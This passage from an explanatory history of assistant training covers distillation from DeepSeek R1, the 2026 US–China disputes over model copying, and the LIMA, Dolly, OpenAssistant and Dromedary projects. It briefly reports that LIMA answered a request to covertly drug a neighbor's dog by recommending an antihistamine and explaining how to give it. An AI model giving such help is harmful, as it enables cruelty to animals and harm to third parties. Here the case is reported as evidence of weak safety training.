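DeepSeek also acknowledges a less direct influence from OpenAI's models, since the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model contained many of their answers. It says it didn't include them on purpose. As a partial check, DeepSeek repeated the R1-Zero experiment on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Alibaba's base model can't have learned to reason from OpenAI's reasoning models, but it may well have been trained on ordinary ChatGPT answers.

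### What R1's students learned

DeepSeek trained the students on the same 800,000 examples it used to fine-tune R1. About 600,000 were solutions to problems with known answers. DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. The other 200,000 covered subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions, and came partly from the data used to train DeepSeek-V3.

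The intermediate version had not yet been trained on preference rewards, so the students learned their reasoning from a teacher shaped mainly by automatic checks.

DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on these examples, without reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. GPT-4o, a much more expensive model that doesn't write out long reasoning, scored 9.3%.

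These students clearly learned more than a style. DeepSeek tested whether the same base models could have learned as much from reinforcement learning of their own. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 reinforcement learning steps on problems in mathematics, programming and science, then compared the result with the student of the same size.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
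|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation won on every test, with the largest margins on the hardest mathematics and on programming. This makes sense because a smaller model trained with GRPO solves fewer hard problems by luck and so has less to learn from, while a model distilled from R1 trains on correct solutions that it might never have found.

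The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher, as Alpaca's $600 figure did. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that going beyond existing models may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Later experiments broadly agree, with some qualifications. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares models trained from the same Qwen base model. A student trained on 920 of R1's solutions scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. Three versions trained only with reinforcement learning, on between 8,000 and 57,000 problems, scored 50.6%, 41.9% and 27.3%.

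A model can't learn much mathematics from 920 examples. The base model scored 16.8%, but with eight attempts at each problem, it solved 46.9% of them at least once. It evidently had much of the ability already, and a few examples were enough to make it use that ability more reliably. The student also solved problems that the base model had not solved in eight attempts, reaching 82.7% with the same number of attempts.

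On easier problems, though, reinforcement learning can do better than distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best of those three reinforcement-learning models averaged 93.6% on a group of standard mathematics tests, compared with 91.4% for a student of R1. The gap is small and both scores are near the top of the scale, but it suggests that distillation's advantage depends on how hard the problems are and how well the rival model was trained. Another reinforcement-learning model built on the same base averaged only 85.1%, perhaps because its training problems were too easy.

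Students can also get worse at what their teacher's examples don't cover. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared R1's students with ordinary versions of the same models on a broad set of practical tasks, mostly in Chinese. The Qwen students improved by only 1.63% overall and the Llama students by 2.65%. Several became worse at understanding text, extracting information from it or writing it. LLaMA similarly got worse on Natural Questions, though it had been trained on conversations rather than reasoning.

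### Was the promise false?

Gudibande and colleagues had concluded that imitation improved style but not problem solving. The students DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs refute the broadest version of that claim, but DeepSeek's experiment differed from the earlier one in ways that Gudibande and colleagues had said might matter.

The Qwen base models of 2024 were much stronger than LLaMA. DeepSeek also trained its students on about 800,000 examples averaging more than 5,000 tokens each, a total of over 4 billion tokens and nearly 30 times the size of the largest ChatGPT dataset. Almost four-fifths of the examples concerned mathematics, programming, science or logic, the subjects on which DeepSeek mainly tested the students. This was what the earlier paper called targeted imitation, on a huge scale, and it had worked in 2023 too.

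The success with 920 examples suggests that the number of examples was not the main factor. It may have mattered more that they taught methods rather than facts. Learning from ChatGPT that the bird in *The Lion King* is called Zazu doesn't help a student with any other question. A long solution shows how to break up a problem, check a step and go back after a mistake, which a student can also do on problems it has never seen. The student still needs to know enough mathematics to carry out the steps, and that again depends on the base model.

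The more important change for the history of RLHF is in what developers had to pay for to build a teacher model. Alpaca and Vicuna benefited from human judgments that OpenAI had bought from its contractors, while R1's students benefited mostly from computing time spent searching for answers that a program could mark as right. Building a teacher like R1 takes hard problems with known answers and a strong base model, much more than it takes people to compare answers.

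That weakens the case that distillation must always lead back to human preferences. It is less relevant to 2023, because nobody had released a model like R1 by then, the available base models were weaker, and GRPO developed out of the PPO training that RLHF had made familiar. R1-Zero also shows that automatic checks alone can produce an excellent problem solver that few people would want as an assistant.

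### The disputes of 2026

By 2026 distillation had become a diplomatic issue as well as a technical one. The dispute is over companies that train on a competitor's answers without permission, at a scale far beyond anything in 2023. Nobody involved objects to distillation itself. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April that major companies routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series, and that academics often distill commercial models for research.

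The day after Toner's testimony, the White House accused actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Science adviser Michael Kratsios's memo also warned that the copies may lose the original models' safeguards. The experiments with ChatGPT suggest that whether they do depends on the training data. A student trained on general conversations may pick up its teacher's refusals, while one trained only on code or mathematics has few refusals to learn from.

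In July, US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers outside the company saw no evidence for the claims and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

The most formal accusation came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. But the agencies acknowledge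 that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique" in research (Kobie, *What is AI distillation?*, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce responded the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. In July, it had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory gave no evidence.

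OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, saying that Moonshot had used wide-scale distillation to improve its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Νιάκα (2026), in *Καταγγελίες OpenAI για «αντιγραφή» μοντέλου από την κινεζική Moonshot AI*, reports 16,000 requests in two days and says that OpenAI linked the core of the activity to Moonshot.

Anthropic's allegations involve much larger numbers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP, notes that Anthropic attributes more than 28 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP cautions that these are a provider's allegations, which nobody has independently verified. The alleged targets were reasoning, programming and tool use, which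 companies now train with checkable tasks and which are very different from the general helpfulness that people copied from ChatGPT in 2023.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a company gained from them. In the experiments, 920 well-chosen solutions greatly improved a model's results in competition mathematics, while 150 million tokens of general conversation didn't improve LLaMA on any of the benchmarks. To judge OpenAI's claim about Moonshot, an outsider would need to know what the 16,000 requests contained and whether Moonshot trained on the answers.

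A Reuters investigation published in November provides better evidence that distillation from American models is common, because it relies largely on what Chinese developers wrote themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

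In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't tell companies to use American models.

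Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal, though Anthropic's terms, like OpenAI's, restrict using output to train competitors. In July, American officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the regulators said they were open to acting in such cases but made no firm commitment.

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

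On an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widened to about 9 by that November. SCSP points out that such figures can't separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. The experiments make it hard to believe that distillation explains all of the progress, because each successful student started from a well-pretrained base model. DeepSeek pretrained its own on 14.8 trillion tokens. But the experiments also show that a company with a strong base model can gain a great deal from a better teacher, so the American claim is plausible.

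## Assistants trained on human-written answers: LIMA, Dolly and OpenAssistant

In April and May 2023, while other developers were copying ChatGPT, three projects trained open assistants on answers written by people. LIMA came mostly from researchers at Meta, Dolly 2.0 from the software company Databricks, and OpenAssistant from thousands of volunteers. These projects test whether human-written answers could have replaced the OpenAI model outputs used to train Alpaca and Vicuna, though all three teams still had ChatGPT's example to follow.

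### Where LIMA's thousand examples came from

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, using only supervised learning.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 |
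| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

Most of the work was in selecting and editing existing text. The researchers took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, along with the top answer to each if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers, because a helpful assistant wouldn't write that way. They used the titles of wikiHow articles as prompts and the articles as answers, changing "This article" at the start to "The following answer". They chose the Reddit examples by hand from highly upvoted posts, because Reddit users often upvote jokes over helpful answers.

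Users' votes therefore helped to select more than half of the examples. FeedME, the method behind text-davinci-002, also kept only text that people had rated highly, but its raters judged a model's answers. These users were voting on one another's writing, so collecting the votes didn't require an existing assistant.

Zhou and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and, separately, on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the answers of the model trained on filtered examples half a point higher on a six-point scale. The filters combined votes with rules about length and style, so the experiment doesn't show how much the votes contributed.

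LIMA's training did involve a little human judgment of model answers. The model's answers improved during training even as it got worse at predicting held-out text, so the researchers couldn't use that usual measure to decide when to stop. They chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

### LIMA against text-davinci-003 and Alpaca

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Bard, 46% against Claude and 43% against GPT-4. Even with ties counted in its favor, LIMA did worse than Claude and GPT-4. Workers preferred text-davinci-003's answer to LIMA's 35% of the time, and preferred LIMA's more often than that.

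LIMA had thus beaten the RLHF model whose outputs were used to train Alpaca. But the two started from different base models, so the result doesn't show that 1,000 demonstrations were more effective than OpenAI's RLHF. LIMA's base model, LLaMA, may have been better.

To compare the data more fairly, Zhou and colleagues trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowd workers preferred LIMA to this larger Alpaca, by a wider margin than they preferred it to text-davinci-003. The two models shared a base model, so most of the difference probably came from training LIMA on a thousand carefully chosen human answers instead of Alpaca's unchecked answers, which came from a model trained with RLHF.

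Length may explain some of this, since LIMA's training answers average nearly 700 tokens, about ten times as many as Alpaca's. The test may also have favored LIMA slightly. One group of the researchers wrote prompts for training and another wrote 230 of the test prompts, and they acknowledge that the two groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them with another model's. They rated 50% excellent and found that 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts that resembled nothing in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed. These tests were small, but LIMA evidently did more than repeat the kinds of answer it had seen. But it was less reliable than commercial assistants, and an unlucky sample during generation or a hostile prompt could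 produce a weak answer.

### Thirty conversations and 13 refusals

The 1,000 training examples contained no conversations. When the researchers tested LIMA in ten conversations, it referred back to earlier messages surprisingly well, but in six of the ten it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges.

They then added 30 conversations, ten that they wrote and 20 that they adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the base LLaMA model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to one in 46. The new version was significantly better in seven of the ten test conversations and tied in the other three. Thirty human-written conversations were enough for LLaMA to hold a short conversation fairly well, far fewer than the 70,000 ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna.

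Refusals were harder to teach this way. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the researchers wrote answers that partly or fully refused and explained why. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to answer unsafely when a prompt only implied the harm. One user wanted to slip a drug that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, and LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

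The result shows only that LIMA's small dataset didn't reliably produce safe behavior. Thirteen examples are very few, and people could have written more, so the result doesn't show that safe behavior requires RLHF.

### A thousand human answers against a thousand from a teacher

LIMA, trained on a small, selected dataset, beat the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, which was trained on a large, unselected one. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared datasets of equal size. They trained three newer base models separately on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, which they chose without checking quality.

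GPT-4 supplied the scores below. The AlpacaEval 2.0 wins are against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Base model | AlpacaEval 2.0 wins, LIMA data | AlpacaEval 2.0 wins, longest Alpaca data | MT-Bench, LIMA data | MT-Bench, longest Alpaca data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.74% | 3.16% | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.76% | 7.13% | 6.18 | 5.80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.64% | 4.80% | 5.18 | 5.32 |

Which dataset did better depended on the model and the test. In direct comparisons between the two Llama 2 7B models, GPT-4 preferred the one trained on the long Alpaca answers 46.3% of the time and the one trained on LIMA's 28.3%. With Llama 2 13B, LIMA's data did better. On benchmarks with fixed answers, LIMA's data raised Llama 2 7B's average from 53.1 to 55.9, while the long Alpaca answers added about one point.

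Length can't easily explain the 7B result, because LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the Alpaca ones and the two models' own answers were about equally long. GPT-4 may have been biased toward text in the style of another OpenAI model, but the verdicts were similar when Google's PaLM 2 was the judge. Zhao and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the two models.

Human and teacher answers were therefore about equally useful at this size. But a teacher model could improve the data faster than people, who would need weeks to revise 1,000 long answers. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT criticize and rewrite each of the 1,000 long Alpaca answers, which nearly doubled Llama 2 7B's AlpacaEval result, to 6.00%. Across the three base models, training on the rewritten answers beat training on LIMA's by 59.9% to 20.2%.

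### Dolly 2.0 and the license problem

Databricks turned to human-written data mainly for legal reasons. In March 2023 it had released Dolly, an older open model fine-tuned on Alpaca's data for about $30. The aim, according to Databricks' *Hello Dolly* (2023), was to show that even old open models could follow instructions surprisingly well. Customers mostly asked whether they could use it commercially. The company's *Free Dolly* (2023) says the answer was "probably not!", because the data came from OpenAI, whose terms forbade competing models.

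Databricks held a contest to get its more than 5,000 employees to write new training data. Employees had incentives to submit examples and improve one another's, chief executive Ali Ghodsi said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). They wrote about 15,000 examples during March and April. The tasks included summarizing Wikipedia passages, writing love letters and poems, and answering opinion questions such as why people like comedy films, according to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023).

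Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI or take information from the web, except from Wikipedia for some tasks. Seven of the dataset's eight task categories came from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

On 12 April Databricks released the data and Dolly 2.0, both under licenses that allowed commercial use. Databricks made the model by fine-tuning Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter base model from the research group EleutherAI.

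Dolly 2.0 was not a strong assistant. Databricks' *dolly-v2-12b Model Card* lists problems with complex prompts, programming, mathematics, facts, dates and humor, and says the model could not write a well-formatted letter, though Pythia could. Dolly 2.0's average score on seven standard benchmarks was 0.568, barely above Pythia's 0.560 and below the 0.583 of the first Dolly, which was half the size and trained on Alpaca's data. Databricks thinks the composition and size of the fine-tuning data explain the result, but says this needs further study.

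These were mostly multiple-choice tests, which barely measure conversational ability, and the two Dollys had different base models. Pythia was also much weaker than the LLaMA model behind LIMA. Dolly 2.0 is therefore poor evidence about human demonstrations in general, though it does show that collecting 15,000 of them didn't guarantee a good assistant. The answers were short, averaging 91 tokens according to Wang, Ivison and colleagues, and most of their writers had no special training for the task.

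### OpenAssistant's conversation trees

OpenAssistant had volunteers write whole conversations (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). More than 13,500 people contributed through a website, playing both the user and the assistant.

The conversations were arranged in trees. One volunteer might ask how to get a wine stain out of a shirt. Several others would each write an answer as the assistant, and more volunteers would reply to those answers as the user, perhaps to say that the shirt is silk. Each path from the opening question down through the tree is a complete conversation, so a volunteer could contribute just one message.

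Volunteers also ranked the competing answers to each message. The website combined their rankings using a variant of Tideman's method, a voting system that settles the pairs with the clearest majorities first. Other volunteers labeled messages for spam, quality and politeness.

OpenAssistant's published data has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Most of the 66,497 conversation trees consist of a single prompt that nobody answered, and 10,968 are complete.

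The rankings record human preferences, mostly among answers written by people rather than by a model. Kilcher and colleagues used them to train reward models and then assistants with RLHF. The gains over supervised training were smaller and less consistent than OpenAI's. The researchers suspect this is partly because InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings of the model's own answers.

### Did volunteers paste in ChatGPT's answers?

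ChatGPT was free to use while OpenAssistant was collecting its data, so volunteers could easily have copied answers from ChatGPT. The OpenAssistant website awarded points for contributions and extra points for highly ranked ones, which gave volunteers a reason to do so.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAssistant's guidelines explicitly forbade using GPT models. Users could report suspicious messages, and moderators could delete a message or everything a user had written. The website also had a "Trollboard" that ranked the users with the most reports and negative labels, so that moderators could check them first.

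These measures relied on people noticing copied text. Kilcher and colleagues say they tried hard to prevent copying, but that some users may still have entered data with automated tools. A few very active users wrote a large share of the messages, so even one or two of them using such tools could have had a noticeable effect. The data also includes 8,576 messages, about 5% of the total, that the researchers count as synthetic.

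When a user asked for the time, Guanaco, an assistant that Dettmers and colleagues trained on this data, began its answer, "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model, I don't have access". ChatGPT often used this phrase. Volunteers may have copied whole answers from ChatGPT that contained it, or they may have imitated the way they thought an assistant should talk. OpenAssistant is therefore good evidence that people can write an assistant's training data, though nobody can be sure that people wrote all of it.

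### Guanaco against Vicuna and ChatGPT

Dettmers and colleagues built Guanaco to demonstrate QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores each of the base model's fixed parameters in four bits. QLoRA cut the memory needed to fine-tune the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, so one professional graphics chip could do so in a day.

The Guanaco researchers used only the top-ranked answer at each level of each OpenAssistant conversation tree, which left about 9,000 examples. Human preferences therefore filtered Guanaco's training data, much as votes had filtered LIMA's. The training used no reward model or reinforcement learning. The researchers don't report a version trained on randomly chosen answers, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped. If some volunteers pasted in good answers from ChatGPT, ranking would also have made those answers more likely to end up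 in Guanaco's training data.

*QLoRA* reports in its abstract that Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance. Like Vicuna's 90%, this figure is a ratio of GPT-4's marks on the same 80 questions, and it has the same faults. Dettmers and colleagues recommend Elo ratings instead, which they calculated from three sets of comparisons.

| Model | People, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 80 Vicuna questions | GPT-4, 953 OpenAssistant questions |
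|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco 65B | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 13B | 975 | 913 | 885 |
| Vicuna 13B | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| ChatGPT | 916 | 966 | 1015 |

The largest Guanaco clearly beat ChatGPT on the Vicuna questions and was about level with it on the OpenAssistant ones. The human ratings should be treated with caution, because they imply that Vicuna would beat ChatGPT 60% of the time, while LMSYS found the reverse from tens of thousands of blind votes. They also place even the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco above ChatGPT. There are more OpenAssistant questions, but they come from the same project as Guanaco's training data, which may have helped it.

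Comparing Guanaco 13B with Vicuna 13B is a closer test of human-written answers against ChatGPT's, because both models started from the same LLaMA model. The ratings in the three columns imply that Vicuna would beat Guanaco 51%, 59% and 57% of the time. ChatGPT's answers therefore gave slightly better results, but Vicuna also had about eight times as many training conversations.

A 13-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca's data did much worse. GPT-4 rated it at 69.4% of ChatGPT's score, compared with 90.4% for Guanaco 13B. The OpenAssistant answers are about three times as long as Alpaca's, and GPT-4 probably rewarded some of the extra length. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that only an RLHF model could have supplied good enough answers.

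The style of the answers mattered as much as who had written them. A model of the same size trained on FLAN v2, a large collection of conventional language tasks, had the best score on the knowledge test MMLU but reached only 47.0% as a chatbot. Guanaco was weak on obscure facts, which it often got wrong with complete confidence.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough to teach the format.

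The 30 conversations fit this well, since they could hardly have taught LLaMA how conversation works. The researchers also found that training a small model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve its answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Guanaco's results also support this. Fine-tuning made LLaMA a much better assistant but barely changed its MMLU score, which was 46.4, against 46.9 for the 13-billion-parameter base model.

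The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measurable version. They ask how much information somebody must add to a model before it does a task well. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ, they define

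C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can include training examples, a small correction to the parameters or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. Solving 90% of a set of school mathematics problems from scratch would take an enormous program. If a short program is enough when it can use a pretrained model, the model already contained most of what the task requires. The hypothesis is then that this is true of many difficult and useful tasks.

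Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three recent open models on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. This is the best quantitative support for the hypothesis so far.

The 151-kilobyte figure doesn't show that the added information is only about format, since that much space can hold about 25,000 words of English. It also doesn't include the work of finding the program, and even a very small program might take a great deal of data and computing time to find.

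They also found a larger role for post-training, which made it much easier to reach performance that pretraining had already made possible. To get the best performance they could from models that had only been pretrained, they needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes (LIMA's 750,000 tokens come to roughly three megabytes of plain text). After the developers' full post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level.

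Critics object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more than 1,000 examples, an argument that Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute to Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and to Lambert. Current practice supports it, since developers would have little reason to train on far more data if it added nothing. Lambert says in his lecture on instruction tuning that soon after ChatGPT's release, about 10,000 good human examples could match the state of the art. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about 300 million tokens for supervised fine-tuning, 400 times as many as LIMA. A year later, the reasoning model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion.

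*Represented but misread* (2026) raises a different problem, because it found that post-training changed more than the format, and partly for the worse. Its experiments intervened in the internal workings of models at different stages of training. The models' representation of a text stayed largely intact after post-training, as the hypothesis predicts. But post-training altered parameters in the early layers and changed how the models used the text to answer a question, which affected the quality of their judgments. In some models, less of the relevant information reached the point where the answer begins.

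The hypothesis therefore seems roughly right about the assistants of early 2023, which mainly had to present LLaMA's knowledge helpfully. It is weaker for later models that had to solve long problems. RLHF could still help even if training after pretraining only selects a format, because comparing answers might select a better format than writing examples does.

### What human examples would have cost

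No published budget shows what LIMA's or Dolly's examples would have cost on the open market, but an hourly wage and a time per example give a rough estimate. Dataku's *InstructGPT and RLHF*, a weak source, gives typical pay of $15–25 an hour for AI training tasks on the freelance site Upwork in 2022. This estimate assumes that a short answer like Dolly's, of about 70 words, takes ten minutes including the prompt, and that a researched answer of about 250 words, like those LIMA's researchers wrote, takes 40 minutes.

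| | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 10 minutes each | $2,500–4,200 | $25,000–42,000 |
| Long answers, 40 minutes each | $10,000–16,700 | $100,000–167,000 |

Alpaca's team paid less than $500 for 52,002 examples. On these assumptions, 1,000 human examples would have cost 5 to 33 times as much, and 10,000 would have cost 50 to 330 times as much. Hiring experts or checking the answers would add to the cost. Honovich and colleagues estimate a lower minimum of 50 cents per human example, but at $15 an hour that pays for only two minutes of work, which is too little for a chat assistant's answer.

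Builders could commission less writing by using existing text. LIMA's researchers wrote only 200 of their 1,000 answers, or about 130 hours of work at 40 minutes each. LIMA still describes the mental effort as significant and difficult to scale up.

OpenAssistant's unpaid volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, including labeling and ranking. If each task took two minutes on average, that is about 21,000 hours of work, worth $300,000 to $500,000 at the same wages. Guanaco's builders used only a small part of the resulting data.

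These sums were large for a university group but small for a company that trains base models. At about $5 per chip-hour, the ordinary price implied by Vicuna's training bill, pretraining the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA would have cost around $700,000. Ten thousand long human answers would have added between 14% and 24% to that. Collecting them could also have been quick. At ten minutes an example, Dolly's 15,000 would have taken each Databricks employee about half an hour.

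## Assistants drawn from base models alone

Self-Instruct avoided the cost of human-written examples by having GPT-3 generate its own training data. From May 2023, researchers tried similar methods on LLaMA, and others then studied how little training a base model needs to behave like an assistant. If a base model can generate most of its own training data, or needs hardly any, developers could have built open assistants without RLHF and without paying people to write many examples. This reasoning fails if the base model's pretraining data already included ChatGPT's answers from the web, so the age of that data matters.

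### Dromedary: 16 principles and five worked examples

Training LLaMA on answers that GPT-3 wrote had lowered its benchmark scores, perhaps because GPT-3 was the weaker model. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* describes Dromedary, an assistant made by training the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on answers it wrote itself. Researchers from IBM and two universities built it in four stages.

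LLaMA first generated about 367,000 prompts. The researchers reused Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks and added 20 kinds of question that a language model can't answer or often gets wrong, such as those that need legal expertise or real-time information. For each kind, LLaMA suggested topics (water, for example) and then wrote instructions about them.

In the second stage, LLaMA answered these prompts. Each prompt came after five worked examples and 16 principles for the assistant, such as being ethical, informative and candid. In every example, the assistant works out which principles apply before it replies. In one, a user asks who is president of the US in 2025. The assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and that the principles on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge apply. It then says that it can't predict the answer, but that Joe Biden was president when its knowledge ended.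 LLaMA followed the same pattern for each new prompt.

The third stage made the principles unnecessary. Let P be the principles and worked examples, x a prompt, and y the answer that LLaMA wrote after seeing both. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to minimize

−log p(y | x)

with P left out. LLaMA thus learned to give, without instructions, the answers it had given with them. This freed about 1,800 tokens in every later prompt, and the fine-tuned model did better on the researchers' tests than LLaMA with the full prompt. After filtering, they had 258,878 prompts with answers.

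The resulting model was terse, and it sometimes recited encyclopedia passages instead of answering the question. In the last stage, the researchers prompted it for fuller answers, collected 358,777 of them, and fine-tuned the original LLaMA on those.

The human input was 195 prompts, 16 principles and five examples, which together took up fewer than 300 lines of text. Nobody ranked or rated the model's answers, and no other assistant wrote any of them. These figures exclude 910 question-and-answer pairs adapted from the Vicuna project, which only taught the model how to identify itself.

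ChatGPT's influence on the worked examples matters more. The answer about the president begins "As an AI language model, my knowledge extends only until September 2021". ChatGPT gave its users that date, although some of LLaMA's training text was newer. The researchers also took ideas for their principles from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback based on written rules. People who had never seen ChatGPT could have written 16 principles and five examples, but with a vaguer idea of what to ask for.

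### Dromedary against Alpaca and Vicuna

The researchers tested Dromedary on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Other trained models graded the answers.

| Model | Parameters | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 57% | 53% |
| LLaMA trained on Alpaca's data | 65 billion | 47% | 47% |
| text-davinci-003 | not published | 60% | 59% |
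| Dromedary before the last stage | 65 billion | 74% | 57% |
| Dromedary | 65 billion | 72% | 61% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 84% | 84% |

Fine-tuning LLaMA on Alpaca's data made it less truthful, while fine-tuning it on its own answers, written under the principles, produced Dromedary, which was more truthful than LLaMA. But about one in nine of Dromedary's answers was truthful only because it conveyed little. Vicuna did much better with a fifth as many parameters.

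GPT-4 also compared the models' answers to the 80 questions that LMSYS had used to test Vicuna. It rated Dromedary above text-davinci-003 and Alpaca but below ChatGPT and Vicuna. Dromedary was larger than the 13-billion-parameter models that produced the Alpaca and Vicuna answers, and it was shown two sample conversations before each question. It lost to Vicuna despite these advantages, which may also explain part of its win over Alpaca. Dromedary did best on mathematics, programming and estimation, where a larger base model helps, and fell behind on roleplay, writing and general knowledge, where a well-organized answer matters more. The researchers left human evaluation for future work.

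Dromedary did best on harmful requests. When asked to choose the better of two answers, it chose the harmless one 91% of the time, compared with 71% for LLaMA, 76% for the large Alpaca and 95% for ChatGPT. The test had about 50 such questions, so Dromedary and ChatGPT differed by two. Dromedary showed the same tendency in its own answers. Asked how to get into somebody else's online accounts, Alpaca suggested phishing and malware, though its teacher, the RLHF model text-davinci-003, refused. Dromedary, which was made from LLaMA using a few written rules, also refused.

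### Humpback: writing questions for answers already on the web

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2023) described a way to get longer and better-informed answers than LLaMA could write. The web already contains many good explanations, but few come with the question they answer, so the researchers, who worked at Meta, had LLaMA write the questions.

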